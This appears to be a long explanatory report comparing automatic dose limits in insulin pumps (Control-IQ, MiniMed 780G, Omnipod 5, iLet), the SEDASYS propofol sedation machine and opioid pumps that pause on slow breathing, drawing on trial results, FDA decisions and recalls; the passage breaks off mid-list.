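Control-IQ can both cut and add insulin, but it limits additions more tightly. It may cut basal insulin to zero at any five-minute step, while a correction is subject to the 60% share, the hourly lockout and the maximum. The sleep setting also turns corrections off, so the pump can only change basal insulin. Tandem doesn't give a reason, but a sleeping patient is the least likely to notice a mistaken dose.

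When the sensor signal is lost, the pump returns to the programmed basal rates, as Basal-IQ did. Tandem Diabetes Care warns that Control-IQ also limits basal delivery to 3 units an hour after 20 minutes without a reading, and that a patient who needs more must turn the feature off. Automatic control resumes when the signal returns, and unlike the 780G, Control-IQ doesn't require a blood test first.

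The newer version, Control-IQ+, keeps the same share and target, according to Tandem Diabetes Care's *How to Make Control IQ Adjustments* (2026). The FDA cleared it in May 2025 (*510(k) Premarket Notification*, 2025). It is for people aged 2 and older with type 1 diabetes and for adults with type 2 diabetes, whose bodies still make some insulin but respond to it poorly.

### Caps on other systems

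Manufacturers have put the caps in different places. The table draws mostly on the July 2026 comparison by ADCES.

| System | What it may add by itself | Main cap on additions | Who doses for meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMed 780G | Basal insulin and corrections | Blood test needed after 7 hours at the maximum basal rate | User enters carbohydrates |
| Control-IQ | Basal insulin and corrections | 60% of a correction, once an hour, up to 6 units | User enters carbohydrates |
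| Omnipod 5 | Basal insulin only | 400% of the rate the system has learned | User enters carbohydrates |
| twiist | Basal insulin only | Maximum rate that the user programs | User enters carbohydrates |
| iLet | Basal insulin, corrections and meal doses | None that the user can set | User announces the meal, system chooses the dose |

A system that gives no automatic boluses can still add a lot of insulin. If the Omnipod 5 has learned a basal rate of 1 unit an hour, its cap allows 4 units an hour. That adds 3 units over an hour, more than the 1.8 units in the Control-IQ example. But the Omnipod 5 gives the insulin gradually and can stop partway through if glucose starts to fall, whereas a bolus is under the skin within minutes.

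The cap on the twiist pump is the only one in the table that the user sets directly. ADCES gives a recommended setting of five times the highest programmed basal rate, so for most users the cap probably protects against a runaway fault and seldom limits ordinary delivery.

### Why meals still need the user

Food raises glucose faster than injected insulin can lower it. A sensor shows the rise only after it has begun, and the insulin needs time to be absorbed. ADCES therefore advises users of most systems to give the meal dose 10 to 15 minutes before eating. Cambridge University Hospitals tells Control-IQ users that the system works well when glucose is stable but responds less well to rapid changes after eating carbohydrate.

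The caps make the delay worse. Suppose the same patient eats 60 grams of carbohydrate and needs one unit of insulin for every 10 grams, or 6 units in total. If the patient forgets to take the dose, Control-IQ waits until it predicts a glucose level above 180, gives perhaps 1.8 units, and then must wait an hour before giving another correction. Raising the cap would help with forgotten meal doses but would also make a false rise in the sensor reading more dangerous.

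The user therefore does more than approve a meal dose. The user also tells the pump that food is coming, which no sensor can detect in advance. On the 780G the user does little else, because the pump calculates the dose from the carbohydrates and the user cannot change that dose. If the pump predicts hypoglycaemia after the meal, it can reduce the dose, even to zero.

Some users get around the caps by entering carbohydrates they don't intend to eat. ADCES warns 780G users against these "fake carbs", which raise the risk of hypoglycaemia. A cap on what a machine may do alone doesn't stop a person from giving it false information, and users who find the automatic doses too cautious have a reason to do so.

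The iLet, made by the US company Beta Bionics, needs much less input from the user. Setup requires only body weight. At each meal, the user reports whether it is breakfast, lunch or dinner and whether the amount of carbohydrate is usual, more than usual or less. The iLet sets the dose and adjusts future doses based on the results. The user can't give a manual bolus or program a basal rate, and ADCES says a hands-off approach is necessary.

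This simplicity is a drawback when the sensor fails. Other pumps can return to a basal rate that a person has approved, but the iLet has none. The user must instead enter finger-prick readings, which the iLet uses for up to 72 hours. After that it delivers no insulin until the sensor is working again. ADCES therefore stresses the need for a backup plan, such as injections.

### The Control-IQ and iLet trials

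The pivotal trial of Control-IQ, published in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2019, randomly assigned 168 people aged 14 to 71 to six months with either Control-IQ (112 people) or a pump with no automatic delivery (56 people). Both groups wore the same sensor. The figures below come from FDA's decision memorandum, which Innolitics republishes. "In range" means a glucose level between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and arrows show the change from the start of the trial.

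| Outcome | Control-IQ | Pump without automation |
|---|---|---|
| Time in range | 61% → 71% | 59% → 59% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 3.58% → 1.58% | 2.84% → 2.25% |
| Time below 54 mg/dL | 0.90% → 0.29% | 0.56% → 0.35% |
| Glycated haemoglobin | 7.40% → 7.06% | 7.40% → 7.39% |
| Time above 180 mg/dL, day | 28.6% | 38.3% |
| Time above 180 mg/dL, night | 22.5% | 39.1% |
| Severe hypoglycaemia | 0 | 0 |
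| Ketoacidosis | 1 | 0 |
| Other reported events of high glucose or ketosis | 13 | 2 |

The Control-IQ group gained ten percentage points of time in range, or 2.4 hours a day. High glucose fell most at night, when no meals interfere and the sleep setting allows only basal changes. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from steady small adjustments rather than automatic boluses.

The last row of the table is less reassuring, with 13 events in the Control-IQ group and 2 in the other group. Twice as many people used Control-IQ, so equal risks would put about 10 of the 15 events in that group, and 13 or more would occur there by chance about 8% of the time. FDA was unsure whether the difference was real. Participants' own ketone meters recorded 14 readings above 1.0 millimoles per litre in the Control-IQ group and 15 in the other group, which suggests no increase with Control-IQ. Also,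 many of the events had to be reported only if the participant contacted a doctor, and people testing a new device may do so more readily. The single case of ketoacidosis followed the failure of an infusion set, the tube and needle that carry insulin into the body, which can happen with any pump.

The iLet's main trial appeared in the same journal in 2022. For 13 weeks, 219 people aged 6 to 79 used the iLet and 107 continued their usual treatment with a sensor. Time in range was 11 percentage points higher with the iLet. Glycated haemoglobin fell from 7.9% to 7.3% in the iLet group and stayed at 7.7% in the comparison group. Time below 54 mg/dL did not differ between the groups, and nobody developed ketoacidosis. There were 17.7 severe hypoglycaemia events per 100 patient-years with the iLet and 10.8 without it. This difference could be due to chance, but the trial was too short to rule out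 a real increase.

People in the comparison group could use any method of insulin delivery, and some already had automated pumps. This makes the iLet's gain more impressive than an equal gain over ordinary pumps would be, but it also makes the two trials difficult to compare.

### Evidence for the MiniMed 780G

The trial supporting the 780G's 2025 approval had no control group. Medtronic enrolled 250 people aged 7 to 77, of whom 212 finished. They had a two-week run-in without automatic corrections, then used automatic basal delivery and corrections for three months. By the final stage of the trial, when doctors could choose the settings, time in range had risen from 54.4% to 71.4% in children and from 66.5% to 80.2% in adults. Time below 70 mg/dL hardly changed, going from 1.6% to 1.9% in children and from 1.7% to 1.5% in adults.

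This kind of before-and-after comparison probably overstates the device's benefit, because people in a trial get more attention than usual and the two-week baseline is short. But four in five participants were already using a closed-loop system when they joined, so their starting levels of glycated haemoglobin largely reflected that treatment. Glycated haemoglobin still fell by 0.4 points in children and 0.7 in adults.

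The FDA counted eight cases of severe high glucose among the children, and no severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis. Among the adults, it counted two reports of hypoglycaemia, one of high glucose and one of ketoacidosis. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether these numbers would have been higher or lower with another pump.

Participants under 18 also used about 16% more insulin than during the run-in, and 33 of them gained more than 2.5 kilograms in three months. Children are still growing at that age, and their age-adjusted body mass index barely changed. In adults, insulin use rose by about 6% and average weight stayed the same.

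### Fully automatic systems

A fully closed loop removes the meal announcement as well. *Fully closed‐loop control with ultra‐rapid versus standard insulin lispro*, published in August 2025, reports a trial in which eighteen adults with type 1 diabetes ate a standard meal without a bolus on two occasions while a system called CamAPS FX controlled their insulin. Over eight hours, their glucose was in range 49.3% of the time with the ultra-rapid insulin and 39.9% with the standard one, a difference that chance could explain. Hypoglycaemia was rare with both, so the system made up for the missed dose slowly and did not overshoot.

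Results over whole days look better. *Fully closed-loop systems*, a January 2026 article on open-source systems, describes the Pancreas4ALL trial, held at a residential camp. Sixteen adolescents spent three days entering exact carbohydrates, three days announcing meals roughly and three days without announcing meals. Average time in range was between 79.9% and 83.3% in all three periods, and there were no serious adverse events. The investigators saw no notable difference between the methods, but the trial was too small to detect one. Neither three days at a camp nor eight hours built around one forgotten meal dose is typical of daily life. A realistic figure for adolescents at home may well lie between the two results.

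Researchers are still studying single meals. *The CRUMB study* (Lo Presti, Scirè Calabrisotto and colleagues, 2026), a randomised crossover pilot, tested unannounced mixed and carbohydrate-rich breakfasts in adolescents.

In type 2 diabetes, the body's own insulin can cover part of a meal, which makes full automation easier. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes*, a 2026 review, describes an earlier crossover trial by a Cambridge group in 26 adults on dialysis. Participants spent 52.8% of the time in range during 20 days on a fully closed loop, compared with 37.7% during 20 days on their usual treatment. Median time below 70 mg/dL was 0.1% on the closed loop and 0.2% on usual treatment. One participant had severe hypoglycaemia during the closed-loop period, while the algorithm was not running. Total insulin was about the same in both periods, so the improvement must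 have come from better timing.

These trials cannot show how often full automation leads to ketoacidosis, because their participants spent less than two patient-years in total without announcing meals. A larger trial, COYOTE, is designed to compare a fully closed loop with standard treatment in 244 adults with type 2 diabetes over 26 weeks. The main outcome in its protocol, *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of fully closed-loop insulin delivery*, is glycated haemoglobin.

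### Software faults and recalls

The Control-IQ trial had to pause twice because of software faults, according to an FDA memorandum republished by Innolitics. One fault wrongly stopped basal insulin and caused wrong correction doses. Several participants received too much insulin, but none of them had severe hypoglycaemia. The other fault involved incomplete bolus requests and wrongly stopped insulin in about 45 participants, one of whom developed ketosis. Tandem corrected both faults with software updates during the trial.

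The harm the investigators recorded thus came from the fault that stopped insulin, not the one that added it. A fault that withholds insulin from dozens of people is hardly safe, although two faults are too few to establish a pattern and the excess doses could have turned out worse.

Caps in the dosing software also do not prevent faults elsewhere in the pump. In February 2020, the FDA gave its most serious rating to a recall of MiniMed 600-series pumps, including the 670G. The ring that holds the insulin reservoir in place could break or go missing, which could cause the pump to deliver too much or too little insulin. Medtronic knew of 2,175 injuries and one death, though an injury report does not prove that the ring caused the injury.

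Another recall, in late 2023, involved the Omnipod 5's Android app. If a user typed a dose that began with a decimal point, the bolus calculator could drop the point, turning .5 units into 5. The automatic caps did not apply to doses that the user was supposed to check and confirm, so the only safeguard was the user noticing the wrong number on the screen.

### The price of a strict one-directional limit

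The Control-IQ trial gives a rough idea of how much benefit would be lost if a pump could only stop insulin, not add it. During treatment, the Control-IQ group spent 12 percentage points more time in range than the comparison group. About 0.7 of those points came from fewer low readings, and the rest came from less high glucose. Even a stop-only pump that removed every low in the comparison group would have added only 2.25 points.

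This probably overstates the effect of adding insulin, since the comparison pump couldn't stop insulin automatically either. In a later trial, published in Diabetes Care in 2020, investigators randomly assigned 109 people who had been using Control-IQ to keep it or switch to predictive suspension alone after the main trial. Over 13 weeks, adjusted time in range was 5.9 percentage points higher in those who kept it, and time below 70 mg/dL was similar in both groups. On that evidence, people whose pump can only stop insulin spend about an hour and 25 minutes less in range each day than those whose pump can also add it.

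The FDA notes that time in range is not a validated substitute for outcomes that matter to patients, such as eye and kidney damage. Glycated haemoglobin, which has a better-established link to these complications, also improved in the trials of Control-IQ and the iLet. The pumps therefore probably improve patients' health, but by how much is uncertain.

It is harder to tell whether harm rose. Low readings fell or stayed about the same in all the main trials, even though the pumps could add insulin, probably because they could also stop it. Severe events are too rare for trials of this size to measure their rate reliably. There were no cases of severe hypoglycaemia in roughly 56 patient-years on Control-IQ, but that result is still compatible with a true rate of about five per 100 patient-years. FDA also noted that most participants had high education and income, so it ordered Tandem to follow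 at least 1,354 users for a year and record severe hypoglycaemia and ketoacidosis every month.

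## SEDASYS: a sedation machine that lowered doses by itself

Propofol, a sedative given into a vein, can stop a patient's breathing within minutes if the dose is too high, whereas too much insulin can take hours to cause serious harm. SEDASYS, which the FDA approved in May 2013, delivered propofol during colonoscopies and upper endoscopies, in which a doctor uses a flexible camera to examine the bowel or the gullet and stomach. The machine could reduce or stop propofol by itself, but only a clinician could increase it. Its maker, Johnson & Johnson's Ethicon Endo-Surgery, announced in March 2016 that it was leaving the business.

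### Why propofol usually requires an anaesthetist

Under moderate sedation, a patient is drowsy but still responds to a voice or a gentle shake. Under deep sedation, the patient responds only to something painful, and under general anaesthesia, not even to that. As sedation deepens, breathing weakens and the relaxed tissues of the throat can block the airway.

Propofol can take a patient through these stages quickly, and people differ in how much they need. It also has no reversal agent, according to the medical education site DocMode. If a patient stops breathing, staff have to keep the airway open until the drug wears off, and may also need to pump air into the lungs. The US labelling therefore restricts propofol to people trained in general anaesthesia.

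Endoscopy teams without an anaesthetist normally use midazolam, a sedative related to Valium, together with an opioid such as fentanyl. Both drugs have reversal agents but wear off more slowly than propofol. Doctors often prefer propofol because it works fast and leaves patients clear-headed, according to Johnson & Johnson's *FDA Grants Premarket Approval (PMA) for the SEDASYS System*. But propofol is usually given by an anaesthetist, which is expensive. Engadget's *J&J's anesthesia-bot loses against its human counterparts* (2016) put the cost of sedation with an anaesthetist at $2,000 per procedure, against $150 to $200 with SEDASYS. Ethicon intended SEDASYS to let a gastroenterologist and a nurse give propofol themselves while the machine monitored patients for oversedation. The FDA approved the machine only for minimal to moderate sedation in adults who were healthy or had mild illness.

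### How the machine controlled the dose

SEDASYS measured the patient's breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation, which is the share of haemoglobin in the blood that carries oxygen. It also tested whether the patient was responsive. A handset vibrated while a voice asked the patient to squeeze it, every three to five minutes according to Lin, La Selva and colleagues (2017), in *One year experience with computer-assisted propofol sedation for colonoscopy*. FDA describes the dosing rules in its summary of the evidence for approval:

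1. The clinician enters a dose rate, which at the start can be no more than 75 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute (µg/kg/min).
2. The machine calculates a loading dose, gives it over three minutes, and then continues at the entered rate.
3. The clinician may raise the rate, but not within three minutes of the last increase, and only as far as the patient's responses to the handset allow.
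4. A yellow alarm, for falling oxygen or slow breathing, suspends propofol. When the alarm clears, the machine restarts the drug at a lower rate.
5. A red alarm for low oxygen or apnoea (a pause in breathing) stops propofol until a clinician restarts it.

The three-minute lockout gives each increase time to take effect before the clinician can add another. Lin and colleagues mention two more caps, of 50 µg/kg/min on any single increase and 200 µg/kg/min on the rate. A clinician who started at 75 µg/kg/min would need three increases, over at least six minutes, to reach the maximum.

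After a yellow alarm, SEDASYS resumes by itself, but more cautiously than the 530G insulin pump, which automatically returns to its full programmed rate. After a more serious red alarm for breathing or oxygen, a person has to decide whether to resume.

Patients with severe arthritis or poor hearing may be unable to use the handset, so a clinician could assess them and enter the answer instead. The limit on increases then depends on the clinician's judgement. FDA considered the results similar in 20 patients sedated this way and 76 who used the handset, but 20 patients are too few to reveal much about rare problems.

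Lin and colleagues argue that SEDASYS was not a closed-loop system, because it could never increase the dose on its own. *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics*, a 2018 review, calls it a closed-loop system. SEDASYS did lower the dose automatically in response to its readings, so the loop was closed in one direction. Closed-loop anaesthesia guided by brain signals can both raise and lower the dose.

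### One episode of falling oxygen

Suppose an 80-kilogram patient is receiving propofol at 75 µg/kg/min, or 6 milligrams a minute, and oxygen saturation starts to fall. SEDASYS also supplies oxygen through a tube at the nose and mouth, and can increase the flow without approval. The table assumes that the clinician has left the oxygen at its default setting and that the patient's breathing has not yet set off a separate alarm.

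| Oxygen saturation | Oxygen supply | Propofol |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 2 litres a minute | 6 mg a minute |
| 95% | 8 litres a minute | 6 mg a minute |
| 92% | 8 litres a minute | Suspended (yellow alarm) |
| 88% | 12 litres a minute | Still suspended |
| 85% | 12 litres a minute | Stopped until a clinician restarts it (red alarm) |

If the patient recovers after the yellow alarm, propofol resumes at a lower rate that FDA does not specify. If oxygen saturation falls to 85%, the drug stays off even after saturation returns to 98%.

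The breathing alarms would often come before any drop in the oxygen reading. Extra oxygen can keep saturation close to normal for a while after a patient stops breathing, so a machine that monitored only oxygen might react late. SEDASYS also measured exhaled carbon dioxide, which disappears as soon as breathing stops. *An assessment of computer-assisted personalized sedation*, a small 2008 feasibility study by Pambianco, Whitten and colleagues, reports that the machine responded to early signs of oversedation by stopping the drug and telling the patient to take a deep breath.

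The oxygen sensor is accurate to within about two percentage points, so a patient whose true oxygen level is 94% may trigger a needless yellow alarm. This does little harm. The patient gets less propofol for a few minutes and may become uncomfortable, but the clinician can raise the rate again later. A needless stop in insulin could do harm for hours, so a one-directional limit suits sedation better than insulin delivery.

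### Why low blood pressure did not stop the drug

Low blood pressure also set off a red alarm, but the machine kept giving propofol at the same rate. FDA explains that the cause may be a vasovagal reaction, in which case reducing the drug may be the wrong response. This reflex slows the heart and lowers blood pressure, and stretching the bowel can trigger it. The patient isn't necessarily oversedated, and lighter sedation could worsen the discomfort causing the reflex.

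SEDASYS lowered the dose by itself only when signs pointed fairly clearly to oversedation. For other signs, such as a fast heart rate or high blood pressure, it called for a doctor. Either of these may mean that the patient is in pain and needs more sedation, so lowering the dose automatically could be a mistake.

The drawback is that propofol itself can lower blood pressure. Lin and colleagues recorded 21 cases of low blood pressure without symptoms among 2,677 colonoscopies at their hospital, and staff treated them by reducing the propofol rate. An automatic rule would also have reduced the rate in those cases, but it would have done so for every drop with another cause too.

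### The randomised trial

Ethicon tested SEDASYS on 1,000 patients at eight US centres in 2007. Investigators randomly assigned 496 to propofol from the machine and 504 to their centre's usual combination of a sedative and an opioid. In both groups, a nurse without training in general anaesthesia gave the drugs under a gastroenterologist's direction.

The main measure was an area under the curve like the one in ASPIRE, here for oxygen saturation below 90%, and it counted only falls that lasted more than 15 seconds. These are the main results in FDA's summary:

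| Outcome | Colonoscopy, SEDASYS | Colonoscopy, usual drugs | Upper endoscopy, SEDASYS | Upper endoscopy, usual drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average area of low oxygen (seconds × percentage points) | 17.8 | 98.8 | 38.6 | 60.2 |
| Patients with low oxygen | 5% | 15% | 12% | 17% |
| Patients with apnoea of more than 30 seconds | 35% | 33% | 38% | 40% |
| Average recovery time (minutes) | 2.7 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 7.0 |
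| Doctors' satisfaction (out of 100) | 92.4 | 75.8 | 92.1 | 77.0 |

In *Computer-assisted personalized sedation for upper endoscopy and colonoscopy* (2011), Pambianco, Vargo and colleagues reported a single figure for low oxygen across both procedures, 23.6 with SEDASYS and 88.0 without (p=0.028). This combined figure obscures the weaker result in upper endoscopy, where chance could easily explain the difference (p=0.315). Chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference in colonoscopy (p=0.004). Ethicon paid for the trial and employed one of the five authors, and the other four had consulted for it.

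Patients on SEDASYS stopped breathing about as often as control patients but had less oxygen desaturation, perhaps because propofol wears off faster than the control group's drugs, or because the machine gave them more oxygen. Ethicon tried to remove oxygen as a factor by requiring at least 2 litres a minute for everyone in the control group. But SEDASYS could raise the flow to 12 by itself, while control patients got more than the minimum only if somebody decided to give it. The trial therefore can't show how much of the benefit came from withholding propofol, and the similar apnoea rates suggest it may not have been much.

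Two centres had far more low oxygen than the rest, in both groups. They treated about a fifth of the control patients who had a colonoscopy but, on FDA's figures, contributed roughly 82% of that group's total area. Leaving them out reduces the averages to about 1.8 with SEDASYS and 22.5 without it. This removes most of the absolute difference in colonoscopy, but the direction stays the same, and FDA found that the difference remained statistically significant.

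Another weakness was that Ethicon let each centre choose the drugs and doses for its control patients. One in five control patients having a colonoscopy received 3 or 4 milligrams of midazolam, although the drug's label recommends no more than 2.5 in a single dose. Heavy sedation in the control group would make SEDASYS look safer. The result held when FDA excluded these patients, but the centres could also have differed in ways that did not involve high doses.

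FDA's advisers also criticised the main measure as a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. A few seconds of low oxygen is a warning sign and usually causes no injury. FDA counted no serious adverse events caused by sedation in either group, so the trial was too small to show whether SEDASYS prevents harm.

Staff knew which patients were on the machine, and this may have influenced what they reported. The monitors found low oxygen in 80 control patients and 35 SEDASYS patients. Staff reported it as a drug-related adverse event in 27 control patients and one SEDASYS patient. The control group's worst episodes were deeper and longer, which explains some of the gap in reporting, but its size suggests that staff were also less inclined to report an episode when the machine was already responding to it.

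The main result against SEDASYS was that 12 of 496 patients on the machine (2.4%) were sedated more deeply than the doctor intended, compared with 5 of 504 in the control group (1.0%). If the risks were equal, 12 or more of the 17 cases would fall in the SEDASYS group by chance about 7% of the time. According to FDA's *SEDASYS Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation System* (2011), a notice about the later dispute over approval, five patients on the machine and one control patient reached general anaesthesia. Ethicon replied that the five episodes were brief and that none of these patients had apnoea or low oxygen.

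The reply is reassuring about those five people but also shows a limit of the alarms. In FDA's description, the machine could not raise the rate for a patient who didn't squeeze the handset, but it could stop the drug only in response to breathing or oxygen readings. A deeply unconscious patient who was still breathing well would therefore keep receiving propofol at the same rate. But Lin and colleagues write that the machine could also reduce or stop the drug if a patient was severely unresponsive.

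### Extra doses during an alarm

A clinician could press a button to give an extra dose of 0.25 milligrams per kilogram when a patient was briefly uncomfortable. For the 80-kilogram patient this is 20 milligrams, which the pump delivers in about 16 seconds. At an infusion rate of 75 µg/kg/min, the same amount would take more than three minutes.

FDA noted that only a 90-second lockout after the previous dose could block an extra one. The machine warned the clinician if the patient had low oxygen or apnoea but still allowed the dose, and it also allowed one when the patient wasn't responding to the handset. A nurse who couldn't raise the rate because the patient had failed to squeeze the handset could therefore still give more propofol by pressing a different button.

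Staff used the button to give at least one extra dose in 267 of 347 colonoscopies on the machine (77%), and these doses made up 27% of all the propofol given. If staff gave an extra dose every time the lockout allowed, they would add about 140 to 170 µg/kg/min, around twice the cap on the initial rate. The figure depends on whether the 90-second lockout runs from the end of a dose or its beginning.

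The gap makes sense if the limit was meant to restrict the machine, not the clinician. An oxygen sensor may have slipped off a finger, and a doctor in the middle of removing a polyp may have good reason to ignore the alarm. But a patient who is short of oxygen can become restless, and a busy team could mistake this for discomfort and give more of the drug that caused the problem. An automatic stop protects the patient much less from this kind of mistake than from staff failing to act. Insulin pumps have the same weakness, since the Omnipod 5's automatic caps did not apply to a mistyped dose that the user confirmed.

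Ethicon could have blocked extra doses during red alarms for breathing or oxygen, when the case for waiting is strongest. Lin and colleagues write that the machine did block them, which contradicts FDA's account. Ethicon may have changed the software before launch, or Lin and colleagues' description may be wrong. FDA's account is more detailed and is probably the better guide to the machine it approved.

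### From refusal to approval

In May 2009, an FDA advisory panel voted 8 to 2 to recommend approving SEDASYS with conditions. It wanted special training, further studies after launch, and one person in the room whose only job was to watch the patient and manage the airway. But FDA's device centre told Ethicon in February 2010 that SEDASYS was not approvable, and formally denied the application that October.

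The device centre called the cases of deeper sedation a "serious safety signal" and objected that nobody had tested whether the proposed training would prepare staff to handle them. According to the FDA's notice, Ethicon argued that the trial had validated the training, because the investigators had received it and their patients had done well.

The two sides also disagreed about what SEDASYS should be compared with. Ethicon had compared it with the drugs it was likely to replace, while the device centre wanted a comparison with propofol given by people trained in general anaesthesia. Ethicon's comparison is useful to a patient who would otherwise get midazolam, but only the device centre's could show whether the machine made up for the absence of an anaesthetist.

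An independent panel was due to hear the dispute in December 2011, but Ethicon withdrew its appeal two weeks before the hearing (FDA's second notice under the same title, December 2011). FDA agreed in return to review the application again, according to The Gray Sheet's *FDA To Re-Open J&J's Rejected Sedasys PMA Without Dispute Panel Input*.

When FDA approved SEDASYS in May 2013, it required an anaesthesia professional to be on site and immediately available. It also required training in propofol's effects on breathing and circulation, for which an outside body had developed a course. FDA was willing to remove the first restriction if two further studies went well:

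- In a study of 866 patients, Ethicon had to record how staff responded to the oxygen alarms. A single confirmed failure to respond would keep the restriction in place.
- In a study of 7,430 patients, it had to show with 99% confidence that an anaesthesia professional needed to rescue no more than one patient in 1,000.

So the FDA was unwilling to rely on the automatic stop alone. SEDASYS could withhold propofol and supply oxygen, but a person still had to open a blocked airway.

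### A year of routine use in Seattle

Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle was the first US hospital to use SEDASYS routinely. Lin and colleagues compared 2,677 colonoscopies there between September 2014 and August 2015 with 2,286 from the previous year, when the same 17 doctors used midazolam and fentanyl. With SEDASYS, patients left the recovery room after an average of 31 minutes instead of 46, and 83% arrived awake instead of 49%. Doctors completed about 99% of the examinations in both years.

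Staff recorded 20 cases of mild low oxygen and two that were more serious, in which they used a mask to help the patient breathe for less than a minute. In one of these two, a doctor called an anaesthetist, but the patient recovered before the anaesthetist had to act. The recorded rate of low oxygen was under 1% of colonoscopies, compared with 5% in the trial, probably because the Seattle figures cover cases that staff wrote down and treated, whereas the trial's came from the monitors.

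The investigators had no record of complications from the year before, so they could not tell whether SEDASYS was safer than the older drugs. Five of them had been paid consultants for the SEDASYS business. Even if accurate, a year without a rescue by an anaesthetist does not meet FDA's standard, because no rescues in 2,677 patients is compatible, at 99% confidence, with a true rate as high as about 1.7 per 1,000.

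Doctors also changed how they used propofol. The average dose was 251 milligrams, more than twice the 105 in the trial's colonoscopies. Lin and colleagues report that doctors gradually stopped giving fentanyl beforehand and used more propofol to compensate. Egan explains in *Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation (CAPS)* that SEDASYS's dosing assumed patients would also receive fentanyl. Egan, who was paid to advise Ethicon, does not discuss what happens without it. The Seattle results show no sign that the change caused harm, but the machine's caps had been chosen for propofol combined with fentanyl.

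### Why sales ended

SEDASYS never sold well. Four hospitals were using it by mid-2015 (Gizmodo, *Robot Anesthesiologists Lose Their Jobs*). In May of that year, Ethicon began a recall because some disinfectants damaged the plastic of the control unit, and FDA placed the recall in its most serious class (ICIJ, *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS*). Ethicon withdrew SEDASYS ten months later, saying only that it wanted to invest in products with more growth (Gapinski, *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System*). A month before the withdrawal, Johnson & Johnson had announced that it would cut about 3,000 jobs in medical devices.

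Others have blamed the one-directional limit. The 2018 review *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics* gives three reasons why SEDASYS failed to catch on, and the first is that it could reduce the dose but not increase it. The US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Case study* describes the limit as a safety measure added to win approval, and also says it made the machine less useful.

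Before Ethicon applied for approval, Pambianco, Whitten and colleagues had already tested a version that could not start any dose increase. FDA may still have influenced the design, since it met with the company six times between 2002 and 2004.

The limit also seems a weak explanation for poor sales. A clinician was in the room anyway and could raise the dose by entering a new rate. Doctors in the trial much preferred SEDASYS to their usual drugs, and the Seattle team recorded only four cases of marked discomfort from too little sedation.

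The review's other two reasons are more convincing. First, the machine dosed too slowly for upper endoscopies. In the feasibility study these took about two and a half minutes on average, less time than the machine needed to give its loading dose. Second, FDA allowed no more than moderate sedation, which did not satisfy all patients and doctors. Goudra, Singh and Chandrasekhara (2014) had warned in *SEDASYS®, airway, oxygenation, and ventilation* that endoscopy often needs deep sedation and that the machine might even raise costs.

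Money and professional opposition mattered too. The American Society of Anesthesiologists campaigned against SEDASYS and, according to Engadget, relented only once its use was restricted to routine procedures. Lin and colleagues add that American endoscopy practices had strong financial incentives to keep using anaesthetists. The requirement to have an anaesthesia professional on site must have made adoption harder still, because it reduced the savings and ruled out clinics without one. Seven of the trial's eight centres were outpatient surgery or endoscopy centres, where the requirement is most likely to be a problem.

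After losing the machine, the Seattle team kept the method and switched towards the end of 2016 to ordinary programmable pumps, which a nurse controls under the same dosing and safety rules. Lin and colleagues called their experience with the first 200 or so patients excellent and expected to report data on the method soon. They don't say in their 2017 article whether these pumps stop by themselves when a patient's oxygen falls. If the pumps don't, the nurse has to notice the fall and stop the drug by hand.

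## Opioid and blood-pressure drugs: when stopping is safe and when it is not

Like SEDASYS, some hospital pumps automatically stop a drug when a patient breathes too slowly. These pumps deliver an opioid, so the main harm from a mistaken stop is pain. Mistakenly stopping norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, could kill the patient within minutes.

### How an opioid pump pauses itself

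Many patients use patient-controlled analgesia after an operation. They press a button, and a pump gives a small dose of an opioid such as morphine. Further presses have no effect until a set period, called the lockout, has passed. Opioids slow breathing, and a large enough dose stops it. Patients who are too drowsy to press the button can't request more, which offers some protection. But they can still get too much if a relative presses it for them or the pump also gives a continuous background dose, and they may already have had too much.

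Nurses check on these patients at intervals, but *Safety of Patient-Controlled Analgesia After Surgery in Children And Adolescents* points out that the visit rouses the patient, who may then briefly breathe faster and seem healthier than before.

An interlock lets one device block another. On the Alaris pump, made by the US company BD, attached monitors can pause the opioid. A capnograph measures carbon dioxide in the patient's breath and counts the breaths, and an oximeter measures oxygen saturation. BD's *PCA Pause Protocol and Alaris™ EtCO₂ Module alarm settings* (2020) gives this example for the breathing rate, which in a resting adult is normally about 12 to 20 breaths a minute:

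| Breaths a minute | Purpose of the setting |
|---|---|
| 7 | An alarm sounds, but the pump keeps working |
| 6 | The pump pauses and sounds its own alarm |
| 5 | Staff at the bedside cannot set the pause any lower than this |

The patient's button does nothing during a pause. According to BD's *Pain Management Portfolio FAQs* (2016), the pump stays paused until a clinician has dealt with the alarm at the pump and the patient's readings have returned to within the hospital's limits. This rule is much stricter than that of the 530G insulin pump, which resumes after two hours whatever the reading.

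Staff can still bypass the interlock. The *Alaris PCA Module Pocket Guide* explains how to turn off the pause for either monitor with a few key presses. The hospital must also enable the feature for each drug in the pump's library, and BD warns that the pump will not pause otherwise.

### Evidence from hospitals and simulations

*Capnography Monitoring Enhances Safety of Postoperative Patient-Controlled Analgesia* (2008) describes the first months of the Alaris interlock at three hospitals near Philadelphia. Of 634 patients, nine (1.4%) breathed so slowly that staff had to intervene. In each case, the capnograph raised the alarm, the pump paused, and a nurse found the patient unresponsive. Four of the nine received naloxone, which reverses opioids, and none suffered lasting injury.

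The oximeter sounded no alarm in any of these cases. All nine patients were receiving extra oxygen, which can keep an oximeter from detecting slow breathing, and seven had saturations above 92%. But one patient's saturation was 76%, low enough to set off any properly adjusted oximeter. The hospitals' oximeter alarms may not have been working as they should, which would make the capnograph look better by comparison.

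The series had no control group, and the pause probably helped less than the alarm. Seven of the nine patients had no background infusion, so their pumps delivered a dose only when someone pressed the button. An unresponsive patient does not press it, so the pause could only prevent a press by somebody else or by the patient while half awake. These seven probably recovered because a nurse came. An automatic pause should help more when the pump is also giving a background dose and nobody comes quickly.

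Sng, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *A preliminary assessment of vital-signs-integrated patient-assisted intravenous opioid analgesia*, tested a morphine pump with a more lenient restart rule. It monitors oxygen saturation and heart rate:

1. If a reading crosses a safety threshold, the pump pauses for a set period and then checks again.
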